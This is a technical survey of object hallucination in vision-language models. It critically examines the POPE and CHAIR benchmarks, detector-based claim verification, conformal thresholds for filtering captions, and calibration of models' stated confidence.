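Most work on object hallucination uses two tests, POPE and CHAIR. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. For the other half, random questions use any absent object, popular questions use the absent objects that are most common in the data set, and adversarial questions use those that most often appear with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a dining table without forks, an adversarial question might be about a fork.

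The full test has 27,000 questions about images from the COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA data sets, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). For A-OKVQA and GQA, Li and colleagues took the labels from an automatic segmentation model. When they did the same for COCO, the accuracy of one vision-language model on adversarial questions fell from 74% to 63%. They attribute such drops to the segmenter's finer labels, but labelling errors could have the same effect. Accuracy on A-OKVQA and GQA therefore partly measures agreement with another vision model.

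CHAIR tests free descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

It covers only the 80 object categories of COCO and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". A mention counts as hallucinated if the object appears neither in the image's human-made labels nor in its reference captions.

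The length of a description strongly affects CHAIR. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIR$_s$ rose from 33% to 63%. Deleting objects from a description, even at random, can lower CHAIR$_s$ but never raise it. A low CHAIR score therefore means little without the recall, the share of objects in the image that the description still mentions.

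Yin and colleagues' POPE results, based on 300 questions of each kind, show a similar drawback. On random questions, the four models' accuracies ranged from 55% to 86% before correction and from 85% to 88% after it. After correction, all four answered yes for between 77% and 79% of the objects that were present. These rates are so close that Grounding DINO probably determined most of the answers. Three of the four models recognised fewer real objects than before, with mPLUG-Owl falling from 95% to 78%.

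### Four queries for each object

A detector's score depends on the wording of the query, so *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sends OWL-ViT four queries for each object. For a dog, these are "dog", "a photo of dog", "an image containing dog" and "dog in the scene". If the image contains a dog, all four queries should get reasonable scores, and their best boxes should be in the same place.

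Let $s_j^{(1)}$ be the highest box score for query $j$ and $s_j^{(2)}$ the second highest. The first part of the method, the semantic score, is the mean of the top scores:

$$S_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j^{(1)}$$

The second part, the spatial score, compares the four top boxes. It links two boxes if they overlap by at least half, and takes the largest group of linked boxes, $C$. Three quantities then describe this group:

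- $\rho = |C|/4$ is the share of queries whose top box belongs to the group.
- $u$ is the average overlap between pairs of boxes in the group, or 1/4 if the group has only one box.
- $d_j = \sigma\bigl(\text{logit}(s_j^{(1)}) - \text{logit}(s_j^{(2)})\bigr)$ is the dominance of the top box over the runner-up, where the logit of a score is its log-odds. The dominance is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the gap grows.

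The spatial score is their product, with $d_j$ averaged over the group, and the final score is the geometric mean of the two parts:

$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho\, u\, \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} d_j, \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}}\, S_{\text{spa}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the top scores for "dog" are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.39. The final score then depends on where the boxes are:

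| Top boxes | $\rho$ | $u$ | Mean $d_j$ | $S_{\text{spa}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four on one dog | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| No two overlap enough | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Two on each of two similar dogs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All four on a cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The first two rows show the intended effect, as scattered boxes reduce the score by two thirds. In the third row, a true claim scores low because there are two dogs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, small or hidden objects can weaken the spatial score.

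The last row shows a more serious problem. If OWL-ViT mistakes a cat for a dog, it may well do so for all four queries, since they go to the same detector and differ only in the words around "dog". The cat would need a mean top score of only 0.26 to match the 0.40 of the real dog in the first row. A vision-language model that repeats the same wrong answer 20 times has a similar problem. None of the four queries uses a synonym for the object's name, so they also can't correct for the gap between "human" and "person" described in the previous section.

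The dominance term may also be low for a clearly visible object. OWL-ViT predicts a box for every patch of the image, so the runner-up can be a second box around the same object. Ren and colleagues don't mention removing such duplicates. If the duplicates remain, the object's dominance could be close to 0.5.

### What each part adds

On the adversarial POPE questions, the spatial score alone had an AUROC of 0.63. When Ren and colleagues shuffled these scores among the questions, the AUROC fell to 0.50, so the spatial score contains information about the individual image, though not much. The final score had an AUROC of 0.85 on object claims from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. The 0.63 and 0.85 aren't comparable because they come from different data. The paper shows the AUROCs of the other parts only in charts.

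A better comparison comes from tests that used each part separately to correct LLaVA-1.5. The first column of results is for GQA's 3,000 adversarial questions, and the other two are for descriptions of 500 COCO images:

| Evidence used | Accuracy | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Top score of one query | 80.2% | – | – |
| Mean top score of four queries | 80.5% | 33.0% | 8.8% |
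| Spatial score | 81.2% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Both parts | 82.0% | 32.8% | 8.2% |
| Random deletion of as many objects | – | 43.4% | 12.5% |

More than half of the gain in accuracy came from a single ordinary query. Averaging four queries added only 0.3 points, or 8 questions, and the spatial score added another 1.5. For descriptions, adding the spatial score to the mean score lowered CHAIR$_s$ by 0.2 points, or one description out of 500, but had a clearer effect on the share of hallucinated mentions.

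When combining the scores for the two parts, avoiding an arithmetic mean matters more than which alternative is used. The AUROC on LLaVA's object claims was 0.81 with an arithmetic mean and 0.85 with a geometric mean, a harmonic mean or the lower of the two scores. An arithmetic mean lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on the other.

### Gains on hard questions and a loss on easy ones

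Ren and colleagues tested the full method on three vision-language models. These are the POPE accuracies before and after correction, averaged over the three data sets:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.3% → 88.5% | 84.8% → 86.6% | 79.9% → 83.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.3% → 88.1% | 71.8% → 84.6% | 67.8% → 80.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 76.1% → 85.8% | 70.5% → 83.7% | 64.8% → 77.2% |

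LLaVA-1.5 got worse on random questions. To see why, let $t$ be the share of present objects to which a model says yes and $f$ the share of absent ones. Half of the questions are about present objects, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}.$$

Solving these two equations with the reported accuracy and F1 gives approximate values for LLaVA-1.5:

| Questions | Yes to present objects ($t$) | Yes to absent objects ($f$) |
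|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% → 80% | 9% → 3% |
| Popular | 91% → 80% | 21% → 7% |
| Adversarial | 91% → 80% | 31% → 14% |

The method made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often, which lowered its accuracy on objects that were in the image by about ten points for every kind of question. Overall accuracy still rose on adversarial questions because the model had many false "yes" answers to correct, but it had few to correct on random questions.

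The result therefore also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the objects asked about that are present. If that share were 80% instead of 50%, the same changes in $t$ and $f$ would lower accuracy on adversarial questions by about 5 points. The correction improves accuracy on these questions only if fewer than about 62% of the objects are present. In LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, about 76% of the objects that Ren and colleagues could label clearly were real.

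The detector may account for less of the other two models' large gains than it appears to. Before correction, mPLUG-Owl2 answered yes to about 60% of adversarial questions about absent objects. Requiring more confidence for a yes would correct some of these errors without looking at the image again. Ren and colleagues didn't test such a correction, but they could estimate its effect by running the full method with shuffled detector scores and measuring accuracy as well as AUROC.

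They also report gains on the existence questions of MME, another benchmark. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 78% to 98%, but LLaVA-1.5's rose only from 96.7% to 98.3%, which is one more right answer out of 60.

### A weight of 3, 1 or 8

For yes-or-no questions, the method doesn't replace the model's answer with the detector's. It starts from the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which is the log-odds of a yes, and adds the detector's evidence:

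$$m = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}} + \lambda\,(S - \tau)$$

The corrected answer is yes if $m$ is at least zero. The weight $\lambda$ is 3 for LLaVA-1.5, 1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 8 for MiniGPT-4. In the invented example, the final score was 0.40 when three boxes overlapped and 0.13 when none did. With the same image and detector output, this difference multiplies the odds of a yes by 2.3 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.3 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 9 for MiniGPT-4.

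The weight also limits which answers the detector can overturn. If $\tau$ were 0.3, the lowest possible detector score would reduce LLaVA-1.5's log-odds by 0.9, so the detector could never overturn a yes that LLaVA-1.5 gave a probability above 71%. For MiniGPT-4, the limit would be 92%.

Different weights are not a mistake in themselves, because models differ in how large their log-odds tend to be. But nothing in the method makes $\sigma(m)$ a calibrated probability. Its input includes the model's own log-odds, which may be badly overconfident, and a detector score on an arbitrary scale. As with agreement and grounding scores, a logistic curve fitted to labelled questions would fix this with one more parameter:

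$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a\,(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}) + g\,S + b\bigr)$$

If $a$ and $g$ are positive, this curve crosses 50% where Ren and colleagues' rule switches from no to yes, with $\lambda = g/a$ and $\tau = -b/g$. Fitting the curve would give the weight $\lambda$ and the threshold $\tau$, as well as a probability for each answer.

Ren and colleagues don't explain how they chose the three weights, and they give no values for $\tau$. They tried weights from 0 to 5 for LLaVA-1.5, but they did so on GQA's adversarial questions, which are part of the test. A weight of 2 corrected 240 wrong answers and made 109 right ones wrong, giving an accuracy of 82.1%. The weight they used, 3, reached 82.0%, so they evidently didn't pick it for the highest accuracy on these questions. At a weight of 5, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for only 72% of the objects that were present, compared with 85%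 at a weight of 2. Readers can't tell how well the method would work on a new model with no labelled test questions unless they know which data determined the weights and thresholds.

### Real objects lost from descriptions

For descriptions, the method deletes every object whose final score is below a threshold, or replaces it with neutral wording if deleting it would break the sentence. It leaves the rest of the text alone. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.4% to 32.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 60.0% to 36.0% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 32.0% to 19.4% for MiniGPT-4. The check added 0.37 seconds per image for LLaVA-1.5, or 16% of the time it took to write the description.

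Deleting the same number of LLaVA-1.5's objects at random lowered the share to 43.4%. More than a third of the improvement, 6.0 of 16.6 points, could therefore come from deletion alone. The remaining 10.6 points show that the detector picks out hallucinated objects better than chance.

However, the method also removes many real objects. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained 1,569 object claims, of which 1,158 were true, 373 were hallucinated and 38 were ambiguous. The method rejected 464. After editing, 164 of the 500 descriptions still had a hallucinated object, so at least 164 hallucinated or ambiguous claims remained. Therefore, at most 247 of the rejected claims were hallucinated or ambiguous, and at least 217 named real objects.

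This calculation assumes that the editing removed every mention of a rejected object. But the AUROC of 0.85 gives a similar estimate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, rejecting the 464 lowest-scoring objects removes about 200 real ones. Nearly half of the deletions would then be wrong, and the descriptions would lose almost a fifth of the real objects they mentioned.

Ren and colleagues report that the edited descriptions mentioned 75.7% of the real objects in the images. They don't give this percentage before editing, so it's unclear how many mentions of real objects the method removed. They also don't say how they set the deletion threshold. A conformal method could choose a threshold that limits the share of real objects deleted.

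### Claims that the method can't test

Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification tests only whether objects are present, not whether the response describes their attributes or relations correctly. In an example from Sahu and colleagues, the system extracts "cups" and "nightstand" for the detectors from the sentence "The disposable coffee cups are upside down on the nightstand". Both nouns can score highly even if the cups are upright or on the floor.

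The method also cannot check counts, because it looks for one region on which the four queries agree. If a response mentions three dogs and the image shows only one, that dog can still get a high score. If the image does show three dogs, the score may be lower, as in the example with two.

The method identifies the objects named in a description by matching words against a fixed list of categories and synonyms. It would never check an object outside that list, although the detector accepts any name. CHAIR wouldn't reveal errors about such objects either, because it covers only COCO's 80 categories.

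Other systems send these claims to different tools. Pelican writes short programs that can, for example, cut out the detected object and ask a question-answering model for its colour. *Kestrel* (2026) sorts claims into types such as existence, colour, count and position, then chooses the visual check by type. This covers more kinds of claims, but each kind has its own error rate. A developer who wants probabilities would have to calibrate each check separately, because a score may be reliable for the presence of a cup but not for its colour.

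## Detector thresholds with statistical guarantees

A system that deletes objects with low detector scores needs a threshold for deletion. *CEBC* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal method to set this threshold as a quantile of detector scores on a small calibration set, without further training of any model. CEBC starts with a description written by a vision-language model, either a single description or the best of several. It then compares the objects in the description with a detector's evidence and rewords or removes the mentions that the detector doesn't support, changing as little of the text as possible.

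The abstract reports fewer hallucinations on CHAIR and POPE, with equal or better caption quality. It also describes the hallucination risk as "explicit and controllable". It doesn't specify which objects' scores are used to compute the quantile, and that choice determines which risk the quantile controls.

### Quantiles over absent, present and all objects

Setting the threshold at a high quantile of absent objects' scores limits how many hallucinated objects the filter keeps, by the argument behind split conformal prediction, but not how many real objects it deletes. Using a low quantile of present objects' scores instead limits how many real objects it deletes, but the filter might then keep most of the hallucinated ones. A quantile of all mentioned objects' scores controls only the share of mentions that the filter deletes.

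None of these quantiles directly bounds the share of kept mentions that are false, which is probably what matters most to a reader. If a share $\pi$ of all mentions is true, and the filter keeps a share $a$ of the true mentions and $b$ of the false ones, then

$$\text{false share of kept mentions} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,b}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}.$$

Suppose a filter keeps 80% of mentions of present objects and 10% of mentions of absent ones. If 30% of the original mentions are false, about 5% of the kept mentions are false. If 60% of the original mentions are false, about 16% of the kept mentions are false, even though the filter keeps the same percentage of each type.

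To keep the false share at or below a target $\alpha$, the filter must satisfy

$$\frac{a}{b} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For at most 5% of the kept mentions to be false, the detector has to keep true mentions about 8 times as often as false ones if 30% of all mentions are false, and 19 times as often if half are. SAM 3's ratio on misleading names was 3.8 at its usual threshold. A stricter threshold can raise the ratio, but it usually discards more true mentions too.

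### Objects that the detector misses

Liu and Mohanty, in *Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models*, tested a quantile over present objects on street scenes from the KITTI data set. They gave each labelled object the highest Grounding DINO score among the boxes that overlapped it by at least half, and set thresholds meant to retain 80%, 90% or 95% of objects:

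| Target | Retained in normal weather | Retained in adverse weather |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| 95% | 70.4% | 68.9% |

Liu and Mohanty attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of getting both the box and the label right. A more specific cause may also be that the detector had no matching box for about a quarter of the objects and the calibration left those objects out. That would explain why the share retained is always about three quarters of the target in normal weather and 73% of it in adverse weather.

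If this explanation is right, the conformal argument was valid but covered only the objects that the detector had found. Including the missed objects with a score of zero would have lowered the threshold to zero, because they made up more than 20% of the total. This would have shown developers that no useful threshold could retain even 80% of the objects.

Liu and Mohanty also set thresholds for CLIPSeg, a model that assigns each pixel to a named category. These thresholds came much closer to their targets, retaining 89.8% of pixels for a target of 90%. But the score was the entropy of CLIPSeg's category probabilities, which doesn't depend on the correct label, so the result shows only that CLIPSeg withheld about one pixel in ten, not that 90% of its labels were right.

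### Responses without any errors

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, give a guarantee for whole responses. Their system, ConfLVLM, splits a response into short claims, scores each one, removes low-scoring claims and merges the rest into a new response. For everyday photographs, they mainly scored each claim by its CLIP similarity to the image, and compared these scores with the probabilities that the answering model gave to the claim's words.

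For each calibration response, they find the lowest threshold that removes enough claims to bring the total error $L$ down to a tolerance $\lambda$. The split conformal quantile of these thresholds then gives

$$P(L \le \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for a new response. With $\lambda$ = 0 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the new response has at least a 90% chance of containing no errors. Each response counts as one example, so the guarantee holds even if claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together.

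Limiting errors to 10% of responses is much stricter than limiting them to 10% of claims. If a response makes ten claims and each has an independent 10% chance of being false, the response has a 65% chance of containing an error. To bring that down to 10%, each claim's chance of being false would have to be about 1%.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs, using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing in each of 50 random splits. These are the results with $\lambda$ = 0, $\alpha$ = 0.1 and the larger of two CLIP models. The last column follows from the reported F1 scores:

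| Answering model | Responses with an error, before and after | False claims removed | Removed claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% → 10.2% | 95% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% → 9.4% | 95% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 79.3% → 10.5% | 94% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% → 9.7% | 85% | 5% |

In the detailed results, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with at least one error fell from 87.8% to 10.0%. The abstract describes these figures as the error rate of claims, but the share of claims that were false was much lower to begin with, probably about a third.

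That estimate comes from a baseline that removes a tenth of the claims at random. Combined with the table, it implies that only about 9% of LLaVA-1.5's claims remained after filtering. In a related test, 100 LLaVA-1.5 responses contained 788 claims. Responses of that length would keep an average of 0.7 claims, so at least three in ten would be empty and would count as free of errors.

The loss of claims was even less reasonable for GPT-4o-mini. About 95% of its claims were true before filtering, but only about 16% remained afterward, and by the same estimate these were false about as often as the original claims. ConfLVLM seems to have met its target here mostly by shortening responses, which a conformal guarantee allows.

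Li and colleagues also compared ConfLVLM with Woodpecker, the correction system that uses Grounding DINO. Woodpecker removed 59% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims and left 41% of responses free of errors, while ConfLVLM removed 95% and left 90% free of errors. They attribute Woodpecker's lower scores partly to Grounding DINO's tendency to report absent objects. But a system that deleted every claim would score 100% on both measures, so the comparison needs to include the share of true claims each system keeps.

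Allowing some errors makes the filter more useful. The scoring adds 3 to the total error for an invented object and 1 for any other mistake. With a tolerance of 3 and the same $\alpha$, the median response from Llama 3.2 Vision kept four claims, whereas three quarters of its original responses had at least ten. At this tolerance, a user would have to accept that a response may contain one invented object.

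GPT-4o labeled the errors, so strictly speaking, the 90% guarantee is for responses in which GPT-4o would find no errors. Its labels agreed well with those of two people on 1,182 claims (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The false share among asserted claims

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, bound the share of false claims among those a system asserts. Their score comes from the vision-language model itself and is the average log-probability of the words in a claim given the image, minus the same average given a black image. Their calibration procedure would also work with a detector's scores.

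The filter had to withhold 82% of 1,440 claims that an object was present, half of them false, to keep the false share of LLaVA-1.5's asserted claims at or below 5%. At that threshold, it asserted about 34% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. It still had to withhold 60% of all claims when a false share of 20% was accepted.

These figures use a threshold chosen on the same claims used to measure the error. For new claims, Xu and colleagues add a safety margin, as in the method for flagging words. They compute an upper confidence bound on the share of false claims at each of 17 fixed thresholds and use the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. The bounds account for testing 17 thresholds, so the chosen threshold meets the target with at least 90% probability.

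When few claims pass, the measured error rate must be well below the target. For a 5% target, a threshold that passes 210 calibration claims can qualify only if at most two of them are false, a measured rate of about 1%. Even if none are false, at least 101 claims must pass for the threshold to qualify. A small calibration set may therefore force the system to withhold almost everything, even if the scores are good.

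### Gathering more evidence

Xu and colleagues argue that a system should look at an image more closely before it withholds a claim. Their method takes five overlapping crops of the image, computes the claim's score for each, and keeps the highest score from the crops and the full image. It can do this for every claim or only for those whose first score falls in a borderline range. The table shows the share of claims that LLaVA-1.5 could assert, tested on 3,000 images with one claim each:

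| Method | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image only | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Crops for borderline claims | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| Crops for all claims | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| Crops for all claims, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% |

Only the first three rows have a guarantee. The last row shows the result of adding the crops but keeping the threshold fitted to the full image. Its false share exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data, even though it looks best. As with a detector's highest box score, taking the maximum over more views can raise a score but never lower it, and it raises the scores of false claims too.

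The remedy is to calibrate on the scores the system will actually use. In one example with a 10% target, doing so raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The claim "there is a kite" scored 0.08 on the full image but 1.30 on a crop around the kite, so the system could assert it even at the higher threshold.

Using crops for borderline claims helped at the 10% and 20% targets but took about two extra model runs per claim. The figure at the 5% target is lower because the search covered seven borderline ranges as well as 17 thresholds, which requires a larger safety margin. With the same margin, the full image alone reached only 4%. A developer with a 5% target would do better to choose the range beforehand or collect more labels.

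CLIP can help here by selecting image crops. Xu and colleagues kept the five crops that CLIP scored as most similar to "a photo of a [object]". With a 10% target, this raised the share of asserted claims to 37%, from 33% with fixed crops and 28% with no crops. These figures come from a less conservative calibration without a formal guarantee. The benefit was largest for small objects, which fixed crops often cut off.

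The method also worked on descriptions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself, in which 20.6% of the sampled object claims were false. With a target false share of 10%, crops raised the share of claims the system could assert under the guarantee from 24% to 34%. With a 20% target, it could assert about three quarters of the claims with or without crops, because the original false share was close to the target. With a 5% target, it could assert none.

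These claims are all about whether an object is present. For claims about left and right, comparing the image with its mirror image raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. For claims about colours and counts, the scores stayed close to guessing, and none of the crops or other image changes that Xu and colleagues tried improved them. A filter with a statistical guarantee therefore has to withhold nearly all claims about colours and counts.

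### Averages and individual images

All the guarantees so far are averages over images, and an average can hide large differences within them. In Liu and Mohanty's results with a target of 90%, CLIPSeg retained 90% of the pixels in static parts of the scene but only 58% of those on kinds of objects that move, which cover much less of each image.

Ideally, the same guarantee would hold for each individual image. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites proofs that this is impossible without further assumptions. A calibration set usually contains no other example of the same image, so it provides no estimate of how often the filter would be wrong on that image.

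Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, is a compromise in which the threshold depends on chosen features of the input. The model samples several answers, a verifier gives each a score, and the method keeps the answers on the right side of the threshold. For images, the feature is the average verifier score $T$, where a higher value means a harder input, and the threshold is a quadratic curve:

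$$\text{threshold}(T) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 T^2$$

The guarantee then holds on average over the inputs, and also under any reweighting that the same features can express. If the features are "street scene" and "kitchen", the guarantee holds within each group. With the quadratic curve, the reweighting can smoothly favour harder or easier inputs, but the method doesn't guarantee the target rate within each range of difficulty.

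Ye and colleagues tested this on captions that Qwen2-VL wrote for Flickr8k photographs, with up to two captions per image. The target was to keep at least one correct caption for 97% of images. They sorted the images into five groups by difficulty:

| Method | All images | Worst group | Captions kept per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 95.6% | 85.2% | 1.84 |
| Always the best-scoring caption | 96.4% | 93.2% | 1.00 |
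| Variable threshold with safety margin | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.42 |

The variable threshold clearly helped the worst group. But always keeping the best-scoring caption also beat the single threshold by a wide margin, so much of the improvement didn't require a conformal method. The safety margin makes the overall rate reliable for a given calibration set, but its formal guarantee again holds only on average over images.

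Keeping at least one correct caption also differs from keeping few false ones, because a set with one of each counts as a success. The method loosens the threshold on hard inputs to make success more likely. A filter that limits false claims would normally have to tighten it, since claims about hard images are more likely to be false. A developer building such a filter can still vary the threshold by input, but can't reuse the fitted curve.

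### When new images differ from the calibration set

None of these guarantees covers images unlike those in the calibration set. If new images contain smaller objects, the filter that kept 80% of true mentions might keep only 40%. With 30% of all mentions false, as before, the false share of kept mentions would rise from about 5% to about 10%.

Which bounds survive depends on what has changed:

| Change in the new data | Share of absent objects kept | Share of present objects lost | False share of kept mentions |
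|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share of mentions is false | Bound holds | Bound holds | Bound may fail |
| False mentions are more plausible | Bound may fail | Bound holds | Bound may fail |
| Real objects are smaller | Bound holds | Bound may fail | Bound may fail |

Each row assumes nothing else changes. A bound on the false share is the most useful of the three to a reader, but also the most fragile. A developer who measures the other two rates can use the formula to estimate the false share for any mix of true and false mentions, including a pessimistic one.

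It is easy to overlook how plausible the false mentions in a calibration set are, because random absent objects are the simplest to collect. Xu and colleagues calibrated separately for each kind of POPE question, using the less cautious method with a 10% target. LLaVA-1.5 could assert 36% of the claims when the absent objects were random, but only 7% when they were adversarial. A threshold fitted on random absent objects would probably let through too many of the plausible objects that models tend to hallucinate.

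Li and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set regularly, giving less weight to older examples, and adding a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. None of these automatically restores the original guarantee. The developer can test the filter directly by labeling a random sample of the claims it keeps on new images, taking one claim per image. If 45 such claims all turn out to be true, the share of false claims among those kept is below 5% with 90% confidence. If several are false, the developer needs to recalibrate on the new images.

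## Verifiers trained for the task and the answering model's own confidence

A developer who labels responses to calibrate a CLIP similarity or a detector score could instead use those labels to train a verifier. The developer could also rely on the answering model's own confidence, without a second model. An off-the-shelf grounding score is worth using only if it beats these alternatives or improves results when combined with them.

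### A verifier trained on marked errors

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams tried to locate errors in responses about images. Each system had to estimate the probability that each character in a response was part of an error, and label each error as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or something else. The data set has 20,000 responses in four languages. Five vision-language models produced most of them, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. The target probability for each character is based on the share of annotators who marked it as part of an error.

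The competition scored these probabilities by how well they correlate with the share of annotators who marked each character. This differs from calibration in the sense of ECE, although entrants often call it calibration. If the shares for three characters are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly even though all three are far too low. A second score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked.

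Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, combined two models. The first is a tagger that reads the prompt and the response with a text encoder, mixes in SigLIP's features for 196 patches of the image, and gives each token an error probability. They trained it directly on the annotators' shares. The second is Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model that they fine-tuned to list the wrong passages. If $p$ is the tagger's probability for a character, and $m$ is 1 where Qwen marked the character and 0 elsewhere, the combined score is

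$$0.55\,p + 0.45\,m.$$

They trained on 13,594 responses and chose the weights on 379 English validation responses, which also gave these results:

| System | Correlation | IoU, responses with errors | Error-free responses left unmarked | Responses with errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.12 | 0.08 | 65% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | – | 0.17 | 37% | 88% |
| Tagger, text only | 0.37 | 0.12 | 90% | 44% |
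| Tagger with SigLIP | 0.37 | 0.16 | 90% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.18 | 89% | 61% |
| Tagger with SigLIP and fine-tuned Qwen | 0.41 | 0.20 | 91% | 63% |

Abebe and Moslem say Qwen has higher recall than the tagger but report no recall figures. The last column is estimated from their detection accuracy, assuming that about 27% of the validation responses had no errors, as their IoU scores imply.

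Fine-tuning helped Qwen mainly by reducing false alarms. Before fine-tuning, Qwen flagged 88% of the responses with errors but also 63% of those without, so a flag multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.4. After fine-tuning, a flag multiplied the odds by about 5. BLIP, the closest in this comparison to an off-the-shelf grounding score, flagged responses with and without errors about equally often.

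The tagger's probabilities seem to depend little on the image. Adding SigLIP's features raised its correlation only from 0.368 to 0.369, and removing them from the combined system left the correlation at 0.413. The tagger has presumably learned which kinds of phrase tend to be wrong in these models' responses. That is useful for new responses from the same models, but it can't show whether a particular phrase fits a particular image. Abebe and Moslem also found that the tagger sometimes flags unusual but accurate details.

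The combined system's small gains over Qwen in the last two columns are hard to interpret. The formula gives every character that Qwen marks a score of at least 0.45, and the best thresholds were between 0.25 and 0.40. The combination should therefore mark everything that Qwen marks, so it can't leave more error-free responses unmarked than Qwen does. The reported difference is about three responses.

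On the English test set, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.32 and the overall IoU from 0.39 to 0.25. People wrote a third of the test responses, and *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) notes that the training data contain no human-written responses. But part of the fall in IoU comes from the test set's smaller share of error-free responses, which score 1 if the system leaves them unmarked. Only about 15.5% of the test responses were free of errors. If the system performed as well as before on responses with and without errors, this smaller share alone would lower the overall IoU to about 0.31.

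It also explains the official baseline of 0.155, the score a system gets for marking nothing. The best English entry reached a correlation of 0.55 and an IoU of 0.48, so trained verifiers can do much better than SpanCalib-VLM, but even the best often disagree with people about which words are wrong.

### Confidence that the model states

The simplest way to get a confidence score from the answering model is to ask for one. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, found that most vision-language models of the time were badly overconfident. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, GPT-4.1 answered 43% correctly and had an ECE of 0.54. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while it reasons, had an ECE of 0.11 on the same problems.

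Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state two confidences. The model first describes the image and states a visual confidence $c_v$, then reasons about the question and states a reasoning confidence $c_r$. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

If the model's confidence is 90% for visual perception but only 30% for reasoning, the overall confidence is 45%, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%.

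Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome, as in the Brier score. This requires questions with known answers, and Xiao and colleagues used 12,000. They had no labels for whether the descriptions were right, so they estimated visual certainty from the model itself:

$$S = \log D - \log H$$

$D$ measures how much the model's word probabilities change when 80% of the image patches are hidden, and $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. $S$ is high if the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its words. The training target for $c_v$ is $S$ rescaled to between 0 and 1.

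For Qwen3-VL-4B, average ECE over thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the confidence also became more informative. But accuracy rose from 52% to 73%, which would make the model less overconfident even if its confidence had not changed.

The original model's reported ECE may also be too high. On one set of geometry questions, the model had an accuracy of 51% and a reported ECE of 0.77, but claiming complete certainty every time would give it an ECE of only 0.49. The strongest earlier training method is a safer comparison, with an ECE of 0.167, an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 70%.

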